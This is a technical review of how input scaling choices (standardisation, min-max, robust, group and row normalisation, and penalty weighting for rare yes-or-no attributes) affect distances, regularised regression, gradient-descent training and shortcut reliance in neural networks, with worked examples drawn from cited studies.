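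On a data set of bicycle rentals, whose columns are bounded, min-max scaling gave the closest match between the trained network and the gradient-descent predictor. On a data set of wine quality, a few outliers squeezed most of the min-max-scaled samples close to zero. The two predictors then responded less similarly to small changes in the inputs, and the gap between their predictions fluctuated more. Li and colleagues call the experiment diagnostic and do not offer normalisation as a solution. It measures how closely the two predictors agree and does not show which is more accurate. The retrieved rows also stayed standardised, so the min-max-scaled inputs were on a different scale from the data they were compared with. The experiment is therefore a good example of the squeezing but weaker evidence of how much harm it does.

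Even without a single outlier, the shape of a distribution affects how much a column counts. Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated columns with different shapes, scaled them, and computed the average absolute difference between two cases. With 500 cases the averages were:

| Shape of the distribution | Standardisation | Min-max scaling | Robust scaling |
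|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 1.13 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Uniform | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Strongly skewed | 0.77 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Two peaks | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Min-max scaling makes the two-peaked column count more than five times as much as the skewed one, while robust scaling makes the skewed column count three times as much as the two-peaked one. An analyst who switches scalers to stop one attribute from dominating may therefore make another dominate instead. Standardisation comes closest to equality here, and it makes the attributes exactly equal for *squared* differences, which average 2 whatever the distribution. For absolute differences, van de Velden and colleagues propose dividing each attribute's distances by their average. They recommend this as a starting point for exploring data, when nobody yet knows which attributes deserve more weight.

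### Attributes with many columns

Suppose a bank codes occupation as 100 yes-or-no columns, one per occupation, and standardises all its columns. Each standardised column adds 2 to the expected squared distance between two applicants, so age, with one column, adds 2 and occupation adds 200. If the only other column is income, occupation accounts for 98% of the expected squared distance, and a teacher's nearest neighbours will be other teachers almost regardless of what they earn.

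In this case normalisation causes the imbalance. With plain zeros and ones, two applicants with different occupations differ in exactly two columns, so occupation adds 2 to their squared distance, or 1.98 on average if all 100 occupations are equally common. That is almost the same as a standardised age column. But each occupation column has a standard deviation of only about 0.1, and dividing by it multiplies the squared distance about a hundredfold. (Yes-or-no columns that are rarely "yes" cause further trouble, which the next section covers.)

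The simplest remedy is to divide each of an attribute's $q$ standardised columns by $\sqrt{q}$, which brings its expected squared distance back to 2. As before, equalising squared differences doesn't quite equalise absolute ones. Van de Velden and colleagues show that, with this rule, the average absolute distance is 1.41 for an attribute with two equally common categories and 1.79 for one with five. The imbalance is larger in Gower's distance, a popular measure for tables that mix numbers and categories. It adds min-max-scaled differences for the numbers and 1 for each category that doesn't match. By their figures, an attribute with five equally common categories contributes 0.8 on average and a normally distributed number only 0.19.

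The same thing happens when many separate measurements belong to one theme. *Cellwise, Blockwise, and Casewise Robust Multiblock PCA for Sustainable and Inclusive Wellbeing* (Daisomont, Centofanti and Hubert, 2026) analyses 104 indicators of wellbeing in the 27 EU countries from 2010 to 2022. The indicators fall into seven themes. "Wellbeing today" has 29 indicators, "Inclusiveness" has three, and gross domestic product is a theme by itself. After standardisation, "Wellbeing today" accounts for 28% of the total variance and gross domestic product for 1%. The paper builds on an established form of principal component analysis for grouped data, which divides every column by the square root of the number of columns in its group so that each theme accounts for a seventh of the variance.

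*Common and Distinct Components in Data Fusion* (2016) notes that if the groups are not scaled, the analysis may almost entirely describe variation within the largest group, when the purpose was to find what the groups have in common. It suggests dividing each group by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For standardised columns, this gives the same relative weights as dividing each group by the square root of its number of columns.

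Whether a group with many columns *should* count for no more than a group with one is a matter of judgement, since 29 indicators may measure 29 different things. Multiple factor analysis, explained in *Multivariate Analysis of Mixed Data* (2014), takes this into account by dividing a group's variance by the variance of its first principal component, the direction in which the group varies most. If a bank records an applicant's balance on 100 days and the balances hardly change, the 100 standardised columns are nearly copies of one another. Their first component has a variance of almost 100, so the method reduces the group's total weight to about that of one column. If the columns are uncorrelated, the first component has a variance of 1 and the method leaves their weights unchanged.

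Which rule is right depends on the learning method, so an analyst cannot routinely weight by group before choosing a model. Gradient descent learns a direction at a speed proportional to its variance, so it learns the shared part of the 100 balances about 100 times faster than it learns age. Multiple factor analysis removes this difference in speed, as would whitening, with the drawbacks described in the previous section. If the 100 occupations are equally common, gradient descent does not learn them much faster than age, because no direction among their standardised columns has a variance above 1.01. Dividing these columns by $\sqrt{100}$ corrects the distances for a nearest-neighbour model, but it also cuts each direction's variance to about 0.01, so gradient descent would then learn about occupation roughly 100 times more slowly than about age.

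### Normalising rows instead of columns

Many neural networks contain *layer normalisation*, which takes all the numbers that belong to one case, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Someone who sees it in a network's design might conclude that the raw inputs need no other treatment. Take an applicant with an income of 50,000 dollars, an age of 35 and two earlier loans. The mean of these three numbers is 16,679 and their standard deviation about 23,562, so layer normalisation gives

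$$(50{,}000,\ 35,\ 2) \;\rightarrow\; (1.414,\ -0.706,\ -0.708).$$

If the applicant were 70, the age entry would change by only 0.0007, even though the result looks well scaled. Income, which caused the problem, now makes almost no difference either. An applicant with half the income also gets an income entry of 1.414, because halving the largest number roughly halves the mean and the standard deviation. Nearly every applicant ends up at almost the same point, so the network would need enormous coefficients to tell them apart.

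Column normalisation compares an applicant's income with other applicants' incomes, whereas layer normalisation of the raw row compares it with the applicant's own age. The second comparison makes sense only if the numbers in a row already share a scale. Values inside a network usually do, roughly, and layer normalisation is used there to keep the *hidden activations*, the outputs of one layer that feed the next, at a steady size during training. It can't correct for unscaled inputs at that stage either, because each unit in the first layer has already multiplied the inputs by its coefficients and added the results. If the coefficients are similar, income dominates that sum before layer normalisation is applied.

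*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of treating inputs in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. It introduces a network for controlling simulated robots, whose sensors measure quantities in many different units. The network standardises each input column with a mean and variance that it updates as data arrive, and it applies layer normalisation only to the hidden activations. Standardising each column was consistently the best method, and layer normalisation of the same inputs gave little or no gain.

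A successor to this network does normalise whole rows, but only after standardising the columns. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) rescales each row to length one. The paper points out that this alone would lose information, because (1, 0) and (2, 0) would both become (1, 0), so it first appends a constant to each row. With a constant of 1, the two rows become (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0.89, 0, 0.45), which preserves the difference in size.

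### Equal variance and unequal difficulty

Two attributes can have the same variance and predict the outcome equally well, yet differ in how hard they are to learn from. The chance of repayment might rise steadily with income but go up and down several times with age. Neural networks learn slowly varying relations before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called *spectral bias*. The steady relation therefore has higher availability even when their predictivity is the same, and standardisation does not remove this difference.

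Beyazit, Kozaczuk and colleagues proposed this in *An Inductive Bias for Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) as one reason why neural networks did worse than decision trees on tables at the time. They demonstrated it with one artificial column whose values bunch around the middle and whose yes-or-no answer switches back and forth many times. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On min-max-scaled values, a small network scored 0.935 and a tree method 0.998. Replacing the values with their ranks, which spreads out the crowded middle, raised the network's score to 0.989 and barely changed the tree method's. The example favours ranking, however, because the researchers generated the answers from the ranks.

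Beyazit and colleagues measured how rapidly the outcome varies in eight real data sets, and found that it varied more slowly with ranking or standardisation than with min-max scaling. Across data sets and transformations, accuracy tended to be higher when the outcome varied more slowly (the rank correlation between rapid variation and accuracy was about −0.7). But most of the accuracy gain came from MiniBooNE, a particle-physics data set, where accuracy was 90.8% with min-max scaling, 94.0% with standardisation and 95.0% with ranking. On each of the other seven, ranking and standardisation changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

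Standardisation can help more than min-max scaling here, even though it only shifts a column and multiplies it by a constant. A larger constant spreads the same ups and downs in the outcome over a wider range of input values, so the outcome changes less per unit of input. Equal scales therefore may not treat attributes equally, because an attribute with an irregular relation to the outcome may need a *larger* scale than the others before a network learns it at the same pace. Beyazit and colleagues warn that scaling up too far produces very large gradients during training, which limits how much this can help.

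Their solution was a layer at the start of the network that blends each column with its ranked version and learns both the blend and the scale during training. Across 14 data sets, its accuracy, normalised to make the data sets comparable, was higher than that of any fixed transformation they tried, and training took fewer passes through the data. On one data set of electricity prices, the learned values were similar across ten separate runs but differed between columns.

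Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation*, take the idea further by using the outcome to decide how to reshape each column before training. They divide a column's range into bins and measure how much the outcome goes up and down within each bin. Each bin then gets a share of the new range in proportion:

$$w_t = \frac{S_t}{\sum_u S_u},$$

where $S_t$ is the total variation of the outcome in bin $t$. If four bins have totals of 1, 1, 3 and 1, the third takes up half of the new range. The order of the values stays the same, but the outcome now changes at a more even rate.

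The study compared nine transformations on 38 data sets with five kinds of neural network, tuning every combination separately. Stretching did best overall, most clearly in regression, where the outcome is a number. Across 12 regression data sets and five networks, it beat standardisation 14 times and lost 4 times, so most comparisons were too close to call. No transformation was best everywhere. Min-max scaling had the lowest overall score with one network but the highest average classification accuracy, by a very small margin, with another.

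Both methods fit the training data by design, which limits their usefulness against shortcuts. A learned scale grows if that lowers the training loss, and stretching smooths any relation that holds in the training data. If an unreliable attribute predicts the outcome in that data, either method could make the attribute easier to learn. The experiments tested accuracy only on data like the training data, where this problem would not show.

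### Statistics that go out of date

An analyst computes $c$ and $s$ once, but the data may change afterwards. Suppose that a bank standardised incomes when their mean was 50,000 dollars and their standard deviation 20,000. Ten years later the mean is 70,000, and the average applicant enters the model as someone one standard deviation above average. If inflation explains the rise, that is an error, and the bank should update its statistics. If applicants really have become richer, the old statistics still describe them correctly, and an update would hide the change from the model. The incomes alone don't reveal which it is. (Averages can also differ between data sources that a team pools at one time, a problem for a later section.)

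Marasco, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues study this in *CLeAN* (2026) for models that keep learning from a stream of data. They trained models to detect attacks in two collections of network traffic, each with more than 2.5 million records. The records arrived in chunks of 500,000, and the model trained on each chunk in turn. Min-max scaling over the whole stream is possible only in hindsight, because it needs the largest value that will ever occur, and Marasco and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. Each chunk can instead be scaled by its own smallest and largest values, but the same record can then get different scaled values in different chunks. A transfer of 500 bytes becomes 0.5 in a chunk that ranges from 0 to 1,000 and 0.0005 in one that ranges from 0 to 1,000,000. An attacker could exploit this by sending one huge transfer to push the other scaled values in the chunk towards zero.

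CLeAN keeps a moving average of each column's extremes instead. If $M_t$ is the largest value in chunk $t$, the running estimate is

$$\hat{M}_t = (1-\eta)\,M_t + \eta\,\hat{M}_{t-1},$$

with $\eta$ close to 1, and likewise for the smallest value. A small trainable layer then adjusts each scaled column. Marasco and colleagues compared CLeAN with scaling by the whole stream, scaling by chunk, and a moving average of means and standard deviations. They combined each with plain continued training and with three techniques against *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier knowledge as a network learns from new data.

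After a poor start in the first two chunks, CLeAN came close to the accuracy of scaling by the whole stream on both collections. The moving average of means and standard deviations did much worse, which Marasco and colleagues attribute to abrupt shifts and outliers in the traffic. CLeAN also led to less forgetting than most of the alternatives, but scaling by chunk usually led to even less. They attribute this to measuring forgetting as the fall from a model's best earlier accuracy, since a model that was never accurate has little accuracy to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, because when the model also rehearsed stored examples from earlier chunks, scaling by chunk kept accuracy high and forgetting low on one of the collections.

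The poor start matters more than the paper suggests. The paper calls the dip acceptable because later performance matters more for detecting intrusions, but the dip lasts two chunks, which is a million records, or about 40% of the smaller collection. Part of the dip comes from the formula, which starts its estimate of the maximum at 1. For example, if $\eta = 0.9$ and a column reaches a million in every chunk, the estimate is about 100,000 after the first chunk and 190,000 after the second, so scaled values that should stop at 1 reach about 10 and then about 5.

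Adam's moving averages have the same weakness at the start, and Adam corrects for it by dividing by $1 - \eta^t$. In the example, this would put the estimate within 0.001% of a million after one chunk, although the trainable layer would still need time to learn. *NASDAQ* (2026), another method for reinforcement learning, applies Adam's correction to its running input statistics. It uses moving averages instead of averages over all past observations, such as those in *SimBa*, where the millionth observation moves the mean only a millionth of the way towards that observation. *NASDAQ* also clips the scaled inputs and leaves out episodes with abnormally low rewards, so that a few failed attempts do not change the scale of later inputs.

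## Rare yes-or-no attributes, where no scaling suits every case

Suppose 1% of a bank's applicants have a past bankruptcy, which a column records as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The column's standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 0.0995, so standardisation turns a "yes" into about 9.95 and a "no" into about −0.10. The column now has the same variance as standardised age or income, but 99% of applicants have a value close to zero, while the rest are about ten standard deviations above the mean.

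This creates a new imbalance for a nearest-neighbour model, as it did with the occupation columns in the previous section. If only one of two applicants has a past bankruptcy, that difference now adds 101 to the squared distance between them instead of 1. The nearest neighbours of a bankrupt applicant will therefore almost all be other bankrupt applicants, whatever their ages and incomes.

For models with coefficients, the answer is less obvious and depends on whether a penalty or a limited amount of training keeps the coefficients small.

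### How a penalty treats a rare attribute

The case of a penalty is the subject of the paper that Larsson and Wallin presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Let $q$ be the share of "yes" answers in a column, so that the column's variance is $q - q^2$. Larsson and Wallin study scale factors of the form

$$s = (q - q^2)^\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0$, the zeros and ones stay 1 apart, as in min-max scaling. With $\delta = 1/2$, the formula gives standardisation, and with $\delta = 1$, it divides by the variance.

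Assume for now that the outcomes contain no noise and that the centred columns are orthogonal, which means uncorrelated. Each coefficient then has its own formula. Let $n$ be the number of cases and $\beta^*$ the true effect of a "yes", taken to be positive. After conversion back to the original zeros and ones, the lasso's estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \max\left(\beta^* - \frac{\lambda_1}{n}(q-q^2)^{\delta-1},\ 0\right),$$

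and the ridge estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \beta^*\,\frac{n}{n + \lambda_2\,(q-q^2)^{2\delta-1}}.$$

The share $q$ drops out of the lasso formula only if $\delta = 1$, and out of the ridge formula only if $\delta = 1/2$.

The lasso and ridge regression need different scaling because they penalise coefficients differently. Getting the coefficient right reduces the total squared error in proportion to $n(q-q^2)$, where $q-q^2$ is the attribute's variance, since an error about a rare attribute affects few cases. Dividing the column by $s$ multiplies the penalised coefficient by $s$. The lasso penalises the coefficient's absolute value, so its penalty grows with $s$, while ridge regression penalises the square, so its penalty grows with $s^2$. To keep the penalty in proportion to the benefit, $s$ must be proportional to the variance for the lasso, and $s^2$ must be for ridge regression.

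The size of the effect is easy to work out from the formulas. Suppose that the true effect is 1, and that the penalty is just strong enough to reduce the coefficient of an evenly split attribute to 0.90 under each scaling. An attribute present in 1% of cases, with the same true effect, then gets these coefficients:

| Scale factor | Lasso | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\delta = 0$) | 0 | 0.26 |
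| Standard deviation ($\delta = 1/2$) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Variance ($\delta = 1$) | 0.90 | 0.996 |

An analyst who leaves the column as zeros and ones and fits a lasso would conclude that past bankruptcy doesn't matter. Standardising the column recovers only half the effect. Both choices are common. In *The Lasso and Ridge Regression Yield Biased Estimates of Imbalanced Binary Features*, Larsson and Wallin (2024) describe leaving such columns unscaled as the most common strategy when there are many of them and most entries are zero. Standardisation is the default in popular lasso software such as glmnet.

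Dividing by the variance removes the lasso's bias, but it is a strange choice for almost any other method. It turns a "yes" into 100 and gives the column a variance of 101, compared with 4 for an evenly split column scaled the same way. In ridge regression it overcorrects, removing nearly all of the penalty on the rare attribute.

The elastic net uses both penalties, so it would need $s$ to equal the variance and the standard deviation at once. No scale factor of this form can do that for columns with different shares of "yes". Larsson and Wallin solve the problem by leaving the columns alone and giving each coefficient its own penalty weights:

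$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - \beta_0 - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_j u_j|\beta_j| + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j v_j\beta_j^2.$$

Scaling the columns is equivalent to setting $u_j = s_j$ and $v_j = s_j^2$, so choosing one weight fixes the other. If the analyst chooses them separately, both can be set to $q_j - q_j^2$, and the estimate no longer depends on $q_j$. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and an equal mix of the two penalties, these weights gave estimates with no visible bias.

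### The price in noise

Among 1,000 applicants, an attribute that 1% of them have gives ten "yes" cases. If the outcomes have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, an unpenalised estimate of the attribute's effect has a standard error of about $0.32\sigma$, compared with $0.06\sigma$ for an evenly split attribute. The heavy penalty on an unscaled rare attribute shrinks both the effect and this noise, and a scaling that removes the heavy penalty restores both.

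Larsson and Wallin work out what happens in the extreme, as $q$ approaches 0 or 1 while the number of cases stays the same. For the lasso the limits are as follows, where $p = 2\Phi(-\lambda_1/(\sigma\sqrt{n}))$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$:

| Scaling | Chance of a non-zero coefficient | Average coefficient | Variance of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
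| $\delta < 1/2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\delta = 1/2$ | $p$ | $p\beta^*$ | infinite |
| $\delta > 1/2$ | 1 | $\beta^*$ | infinite |

If $\lambda_1$ is twice $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, for instance, $p$ is about 0.05. In the bottom row, the lasso always keeps the attribute and gets its effect right on average. But the chance of keeping it also approaches 1 when the true effect is zero, and the average is right only because huge overestimates and underestimates cancel. No real column reaches these limits, because any column of 1,000 cases that isn't constant contains at least one "yes". The limits do show that a larger $\delta$ means less bias against rare attributes and more variance. Ridge regression has the same trade-off, and its variance already grows without limit for any $\delta$ above 1/4, which includes the unbiased choice.

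In one simulation, Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to 500 cases with 1,000 yes-or-no attributes. Twenty of the attributes had equal effects, with shares of "yes" from 50% to 99%. Without scaling, the lasso consistently gave the most unbalanced of the twenty a coefficient of zero. Stronger scaling (a larger $\delta$) recovered more of its effect, but the estimates varied more from run to run. In another simulation, dividing by the variance helped the lasso find unbalanced attributes that mattered, but also made it select more irrelevant ones.

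The least biased scaling does not always give the best predictions. In a simulation, standardisation or variance scaling predicted better when the attributes that mattered were very unbalanced, but leaving them unscaled was better when they were evenly split. On real data sets, scaling by the average absolute deviation, which amounts to variance scaling for yes-or-no columns, generally gave poor predictions. The best results on most data sets came from standardising the continuous columns and choosing $\delta$ for the yes-or-no columns by cross-validation, which tries each setting on held-out cases.

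The choice of scaling matters more to someone who wants to interpret the coefficients. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to a data set on the structure of drug molecules, with 186 cases and 60 columns, many of the columns very unbalanced. The five attributes with the largest coefficients under standardisation all had coefficients of zero under maximum-absolute-value scaling. They also turned every column of the Boston housing data into a yes-or-no attribute and compared the order in which the lasso picked the attributes with the order of their least-squares coefficients. The rank correlation was 0.73 with variance scaling, 0.57 with standardisation and 0.50 with min-max scaling. Least squares has no penalty and so no such bias against rare attributes, though its coefficients are only estimates too.

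### The belief inside a scale factor

When a table mixes yes-or-no and continuous columns, there is also the question of how large a change in income should count as comparable to the step from "no" to "yes". Larsson and Wallin call this change $\kappa$ and measure it in standard deviations of the continuous attribute. If the analyst standardises income, the lasso treats the two effects alike only when the scale factor of the yes-or-no column is $\kappa(q-q^2)$. Any scale factor therefore implies a value of $\kappa$, even if the analyst never considered one.

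Leaving an evenly split column as zeros and ones implies $\kappa = 4$. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, the lasso then shrinks the effect of a "yes" by the same amount as the effect of an extra 80,000 dollars. For an attribute present in 1% of cases, leaving the column as zeros and ones implies $\kappa = 101$, or about two million dollars. Standardising the yes-or-no columns instead implies a $\kappa$ of 2 for the evenly split attribute and about 10 for the rare one.

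Larsson and Wallin use $\kappa = 2$ throughout, following a proposal by the statistician Andrew Gelman, but stress that the value should come from knowledge of the data where possible. Ridge regression doesn't require this choice. It shrinks each effect by a percentage instead of subtracting an amount, so standardisation treats the two kinds of attribute alike for every $\kappa$.

Removing the bias against rare attributes also assumes something: that a rare attribute matters as much for the people who have it as a common attribute does for the people who have that one. This is plausible for a past bankruptcy, but much less so for each of 10,000 rare words in the text of an application, where the analyst may want a heavier penalty on rare columns.

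The same reasoning applies to interactions, which are columns made by multiplying two attributes. Analysts often standardise these columns, but in a simulation with one yes-or-no and one continuous attribute, doing so shrank the interaction's coefficient too much unless the yes-or-no attribute was close to evenly split. Multiplying the two attributes' own scale factors and scaling the interaction by the result gave the correct effect.

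All the formulas above assume orthogonal columns, which real tables almost never have. Larsson and Wallin argue that this matters less than it seems, partly because a rare attribute can't correlate strongly with a common one. By their formula, the correlation between a 1% attribute and an evenly split one is at most about 0.10. In their simulations with correlated columns, the bias against unbalanced attributes was at least as strong as with orthogonal columns. But the argument doesn't cover two attributes that are both rare. For example, a past bankruptcy and a past court judgment could each apply to 1% of applicants, mostly the same people. The formula then allows any correlation up to 1, and the lasso tends to keep one of the two attributes and drop the other, whatever the scaling.

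### When training length replaces the penalty

A model without a penalty can still give too little weight to a rare attribute if training stops early. Larsson gives an example with two attributes, one present in half of the cases and the other in 2%, both with a true coefficient of 1. When training stops after 20 steps, the common attribute's coefficient has reached 0.88 with or without standardisation, while the rare attribute's has reached 0.88 with standardisation but only 0.15 without it.

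That example has no noise, which researchers had already warned about. By Larsson's account, Bordes, Bottou and colleagues (2010) cautioned in *Erratum*, a correction to their own training method, that standardising very rare features can hurt performance on test data. Milligan, Kunstner and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Matters for Optimization Performance on Graph Neural Networks*, found that better-motivated normalisation sped up training for both gradient descent and Adam. However, they trained without random sampling, and said that standardising rare yes-or-no features might add randomness to the updates. Neither paper establishes whether careful tuning would remove the problem.

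Larsson answers this for a model small enough to analyse exactly. A common attribute is present in half of all cases, and a rare one, independent of it, in a share $q$. The outcome is

$$y = \beta_C^*\,x_C + \beta_R^*\,x_R + \varepsilon,$$

where $x_C$ and $x_R$ are the centred attributes and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Training starts with both coefficients at zero and uses each new case for one step of stochastic gradient descent. The measure of success is the prediction error among cases that have the rare attribute, leaving out the noise that no model could predict:

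$$R = \tfrac{1}{8}\,E[(\beta_C - \beta_C^*)^2] + \tfrac{(1-q)^2}{2}\,E[(\beta_R - \beta_R^*)^2].$$

Averaging over all cases instead would replace $(1-q)^2$ with $q(1-q)$. If 1% of cases have the attribute, errors in the rare coefficient would then get 1/99 of the weight, so a bank could badly misjudge bankrupt applicants with hardly any effect on its average error.

Tuning the learning rate cannot make standardised and unscaled training equivalent, because a single rate scales both coefficients' steps by the same factor. Suppose $q$ is 1% and the learning rates are set so that both methods learn the common coefficient equally fast. Standardised training then learns the rare coefficient about 25 times faster than unscaled training, but each step adds on average about 640 times as much noise variance to that coefficient. The noise comes from the few "yes" cases. With standardisation, one bankrupt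 applicant with an unlucky outcome moves the rare coefficient 50 times as far as a typical case with the same error moves the common one.

A lower learning rate reduces the noise but slows learning, and training is limited to $M$ cases. The paper's Theorem 3.1 compares the two methods when each uses the best constant learning rate and stopping time within that limit. The theorem applies when there is some noise, $q$ is at most 0.04, and $Mq(1-q)$ is between 1 and 4. For a 1% attribute, this means 102 to 404 training cases, of which about one to four are expected to be "yes".

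| Dominant signal | Condition | Method with the lower error | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare attribute | $(\beta_R^*)^2 = \sigma^2$, $(\beta_C^*)^2 \le \sigma^2/100$ | standardised | at least $\sigma^2/1000$ |
| Common attribute | $(\beta_C^*)^2 = \sigma^2$, $(\beta_R^*)^2 \le \sigma^2/100$ | unscaled | at least $\sigma^2/50$ |

The guaranteed gap for a dominant rare signal is tiny, since an untrained model has an error of only about $\sigma^2/2$ in that case. The actual gaps are larger. In one of Larsson's calculations, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, a dominant rare signal and an attribute present in one case in 10,000, the lowest errors were 0.229 with standardisation and 0.256 without. With a dominant common signal and a 2% attribute, they were 0.090 with standardisation and 0.016 without. In these two examples, standardising unnecessarily added 0.074 to the error, while failing to standardise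 when it would have helped added only 0.027.

Unscaled training does so well in the second example because it can learn the common signal quickly at a low learning rate while leaving the rare coefficient close to zero, which is nearly correct. Standardised training learns both coefficients at the same pace, so it either fits noise from the rare cases or stops before it has learned the common signal.

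Between these two extremes, the better scaling changes exactly once. Larsson proves this by gradually shifting signal from the common attribute to the rare one while keeping the untrained model's error in the rare group constant. The result holds in the limit as the rare attribute becomes ever rarer, with the expected number of rare training cases held fixed. In an example with two expected rare cases, standardisation becomes better once the rare attribute accounts for about 84% of that initial error. The coefficients at that point are similar, about 0.92 for the rare attribute and 0.81 for the common one, because an evenly split attribute moves each case by only half its coefficient.

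The amount of noise also matters. In another limiting example, where most of the signal comes from the rare attribute, unscaled training is slightly better when there is no noise or the noise variance is 100, and standardisation is better when the variance is 0.1 or 1. More training eventually favours standardisation, provided that there is noise and the rare attribute has some effect, but in one case unscaled training still had the lower error with 100,000 expected rare cases. An analyst who doesn't know the signals or the noise in advance therefore can't choose correctly from the attribute's rarity alone.

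### Choosing a model after training

The theorem assumes that the analyst fixes the learning rate and stopping time before training. It also assumes that every case is new, that the true means and standard deviations are known, and that the model's constant term stays at zero. Larsson relaxed the last three assumptions in simulations with eight versions of training, two pairs of signals, two degrees of rarity and three limits on training. The two methods ranked in the same order as in the theorem in all 96 comparisons. The order also held in separate calculations with up to 64 common attributes, although the gaps between the methods changed.

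In practice, people usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on held-out validation data. This can reverse the order. In the following example the rare signal dominates, 2% of cases have the rare attribute, and the model also learns its constant term. The figures are average errors in the rare group over 4,096 training runs:

| Selection rule | Unscaled | Standardised |
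|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed before training | 0.241 | 0.136 |
| Lowest rare-group error on 2,048 validation cases | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| Lowest true rare-group error | 0.001 | 0.018 |

The last rule is a benchmark that no analyst could apply, but it shows that the reversal isn't due to noisy validation data. For a case with the rare attribute, the prediction includes both the constant and the rare coefficient, so errors in the two can cancel. The unscaled models selected under the last rule had large errors in both that cancelled almost completely.

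Cancellation makes the unscaled models' advantage less impressive than it looks in the table. The other 98% of cases lack the rare attribute, so nothing cancels the error in the constant for them. Larsson's figures imply that the selected unscaled models' predictions for these cases are typically off by about 0.68, when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A bank, for example, would rarely choose a model only by its error on bankrupt applicants. Cancellation also doesn't explain every reversal, since some occurred in models whose constant term stayed at zero.

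One of those had a simpler cause. When 0.5% of cases had the rare attribute and the validation set had only 128 cases, more than half of the validation sets contained no rare case. The selection then relied on the average error over the cases present. Standardised training had a lower error in the rare group by 0.105 when the validation set contained rare cases, but a higher error by 2.193 when it contained none, which is far more than the error of an untrained model. An analyst should therefore check that the validation set contains the relevant rare cases before using it to choose a scaling.

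The two-attribute model also omits much of what makes real tables difficult. Bankrupt applicants probably differ from others in income and age, but Larsson's error formula assumes that the common attribute is equally common in both groups. When attributes are correlated, an error in one coefficient also affects the training of the other, so the guaranteed gaps no longer apply. The analysis covers only a linear model with a constant learning rate, not methods such as Adam. This matters because rare attributes were one of the reasons for developing separate learning rates. Fox (2014) introduces AdaGrad in lecture slides by remarking that rare features are often very informative. The rare attribute also has the same effect in the test cases as in training, so an analyst can't use the results to decide which scaling is safer when a rare attribute is a shortcut.

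## Experiments that set an attribute's scale against its reliability

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could set scale and reliability separately, to find out how the two trade off. Their 2023 paper, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, introduced the framework of predictivity and availability. Earlier experiments had mostly varied predictivity alone, and an earlier measure of a feature's "strength" had combined predictivity with availability.

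### Two hidden numbers in 100 columns

Every case has a right answer $y$, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Within each class both numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Their means are $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, so a larger $\mu$ puts the two classes further apart and makes the feature more reliable. The predictivity of feature $i$ is

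$$\rho_i = \Phi(\mu_i),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one of 0.85 requires 1.04.

The network never receives the hidden numbers themselves. Its input is a row of 100 columns,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random patterns of 100 numbers, each with length one. The *amplification* factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the scales. Doubling $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut's contribution to every column twice as large but leaves its predictivity alone. Amplification also stands for repetition, since copying a feature into $k$ columns has the same effect on its total size as multiplying it by $\sqrt{k}$. A ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ of 64 therefore corresponds to 4,096 copies of the shortcut for each copy of the core feature.

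Each data set had 3,200 training cases, and the results are averages over 10 runs. The standard network had eight layers of 128 units with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Hermann and colleagues trained it with stochastic gradient descent to minimise the squared error for 100 passes through the data, or 5,000 steps.

To measure what a trained network relies on, they gave it 900 test points on a regular grid of shortcut and core values. Half of these points have hidden numbers with opposite signs, so the two features disagree about the answer. With $\hat{y}_i$ equal to 1 or 0 for the network's two possible answers,

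$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

A network scores 1 if it uses only the shortcut, −1 if it uses only the core feature, and 0 if it uses both equally. The shortcut bias is this score minus the score of the optimal classifier, which is linear for these data.

Because of that subtraction, a network can have a positive bias and still follow the core feature more than the shortcut. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and a correlation of 0.6, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut, and its reliance is about −0.67. At these predictivities, a network with a bias of 0.53, the value in an example that the paper illustrates, would rely on the shortcut much more than the optimal classifier does, but would still follow the core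 feature slightly more than the shortcut.

### What the networks relied on

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9 and differed only in scale, the networks relied more on the larger-scale feature. Once the scale ratio was high enough, the networks had a positive shortcut bias even when the shortcut was less reliable than the core feature. The general pattern held when the correlation between the features was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6.

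Hermann and colleagues then fixed the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85 and the scale ratio at 64, and varied the shape of the network. Deeper networks had a larger bias. In a separate comparison, with equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, they changed only the activation function in a network with two layers of 128 units. ReLU and tanh produced a larger bias than a linear activation. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias, while they described linear networks as "relatively unbiased".

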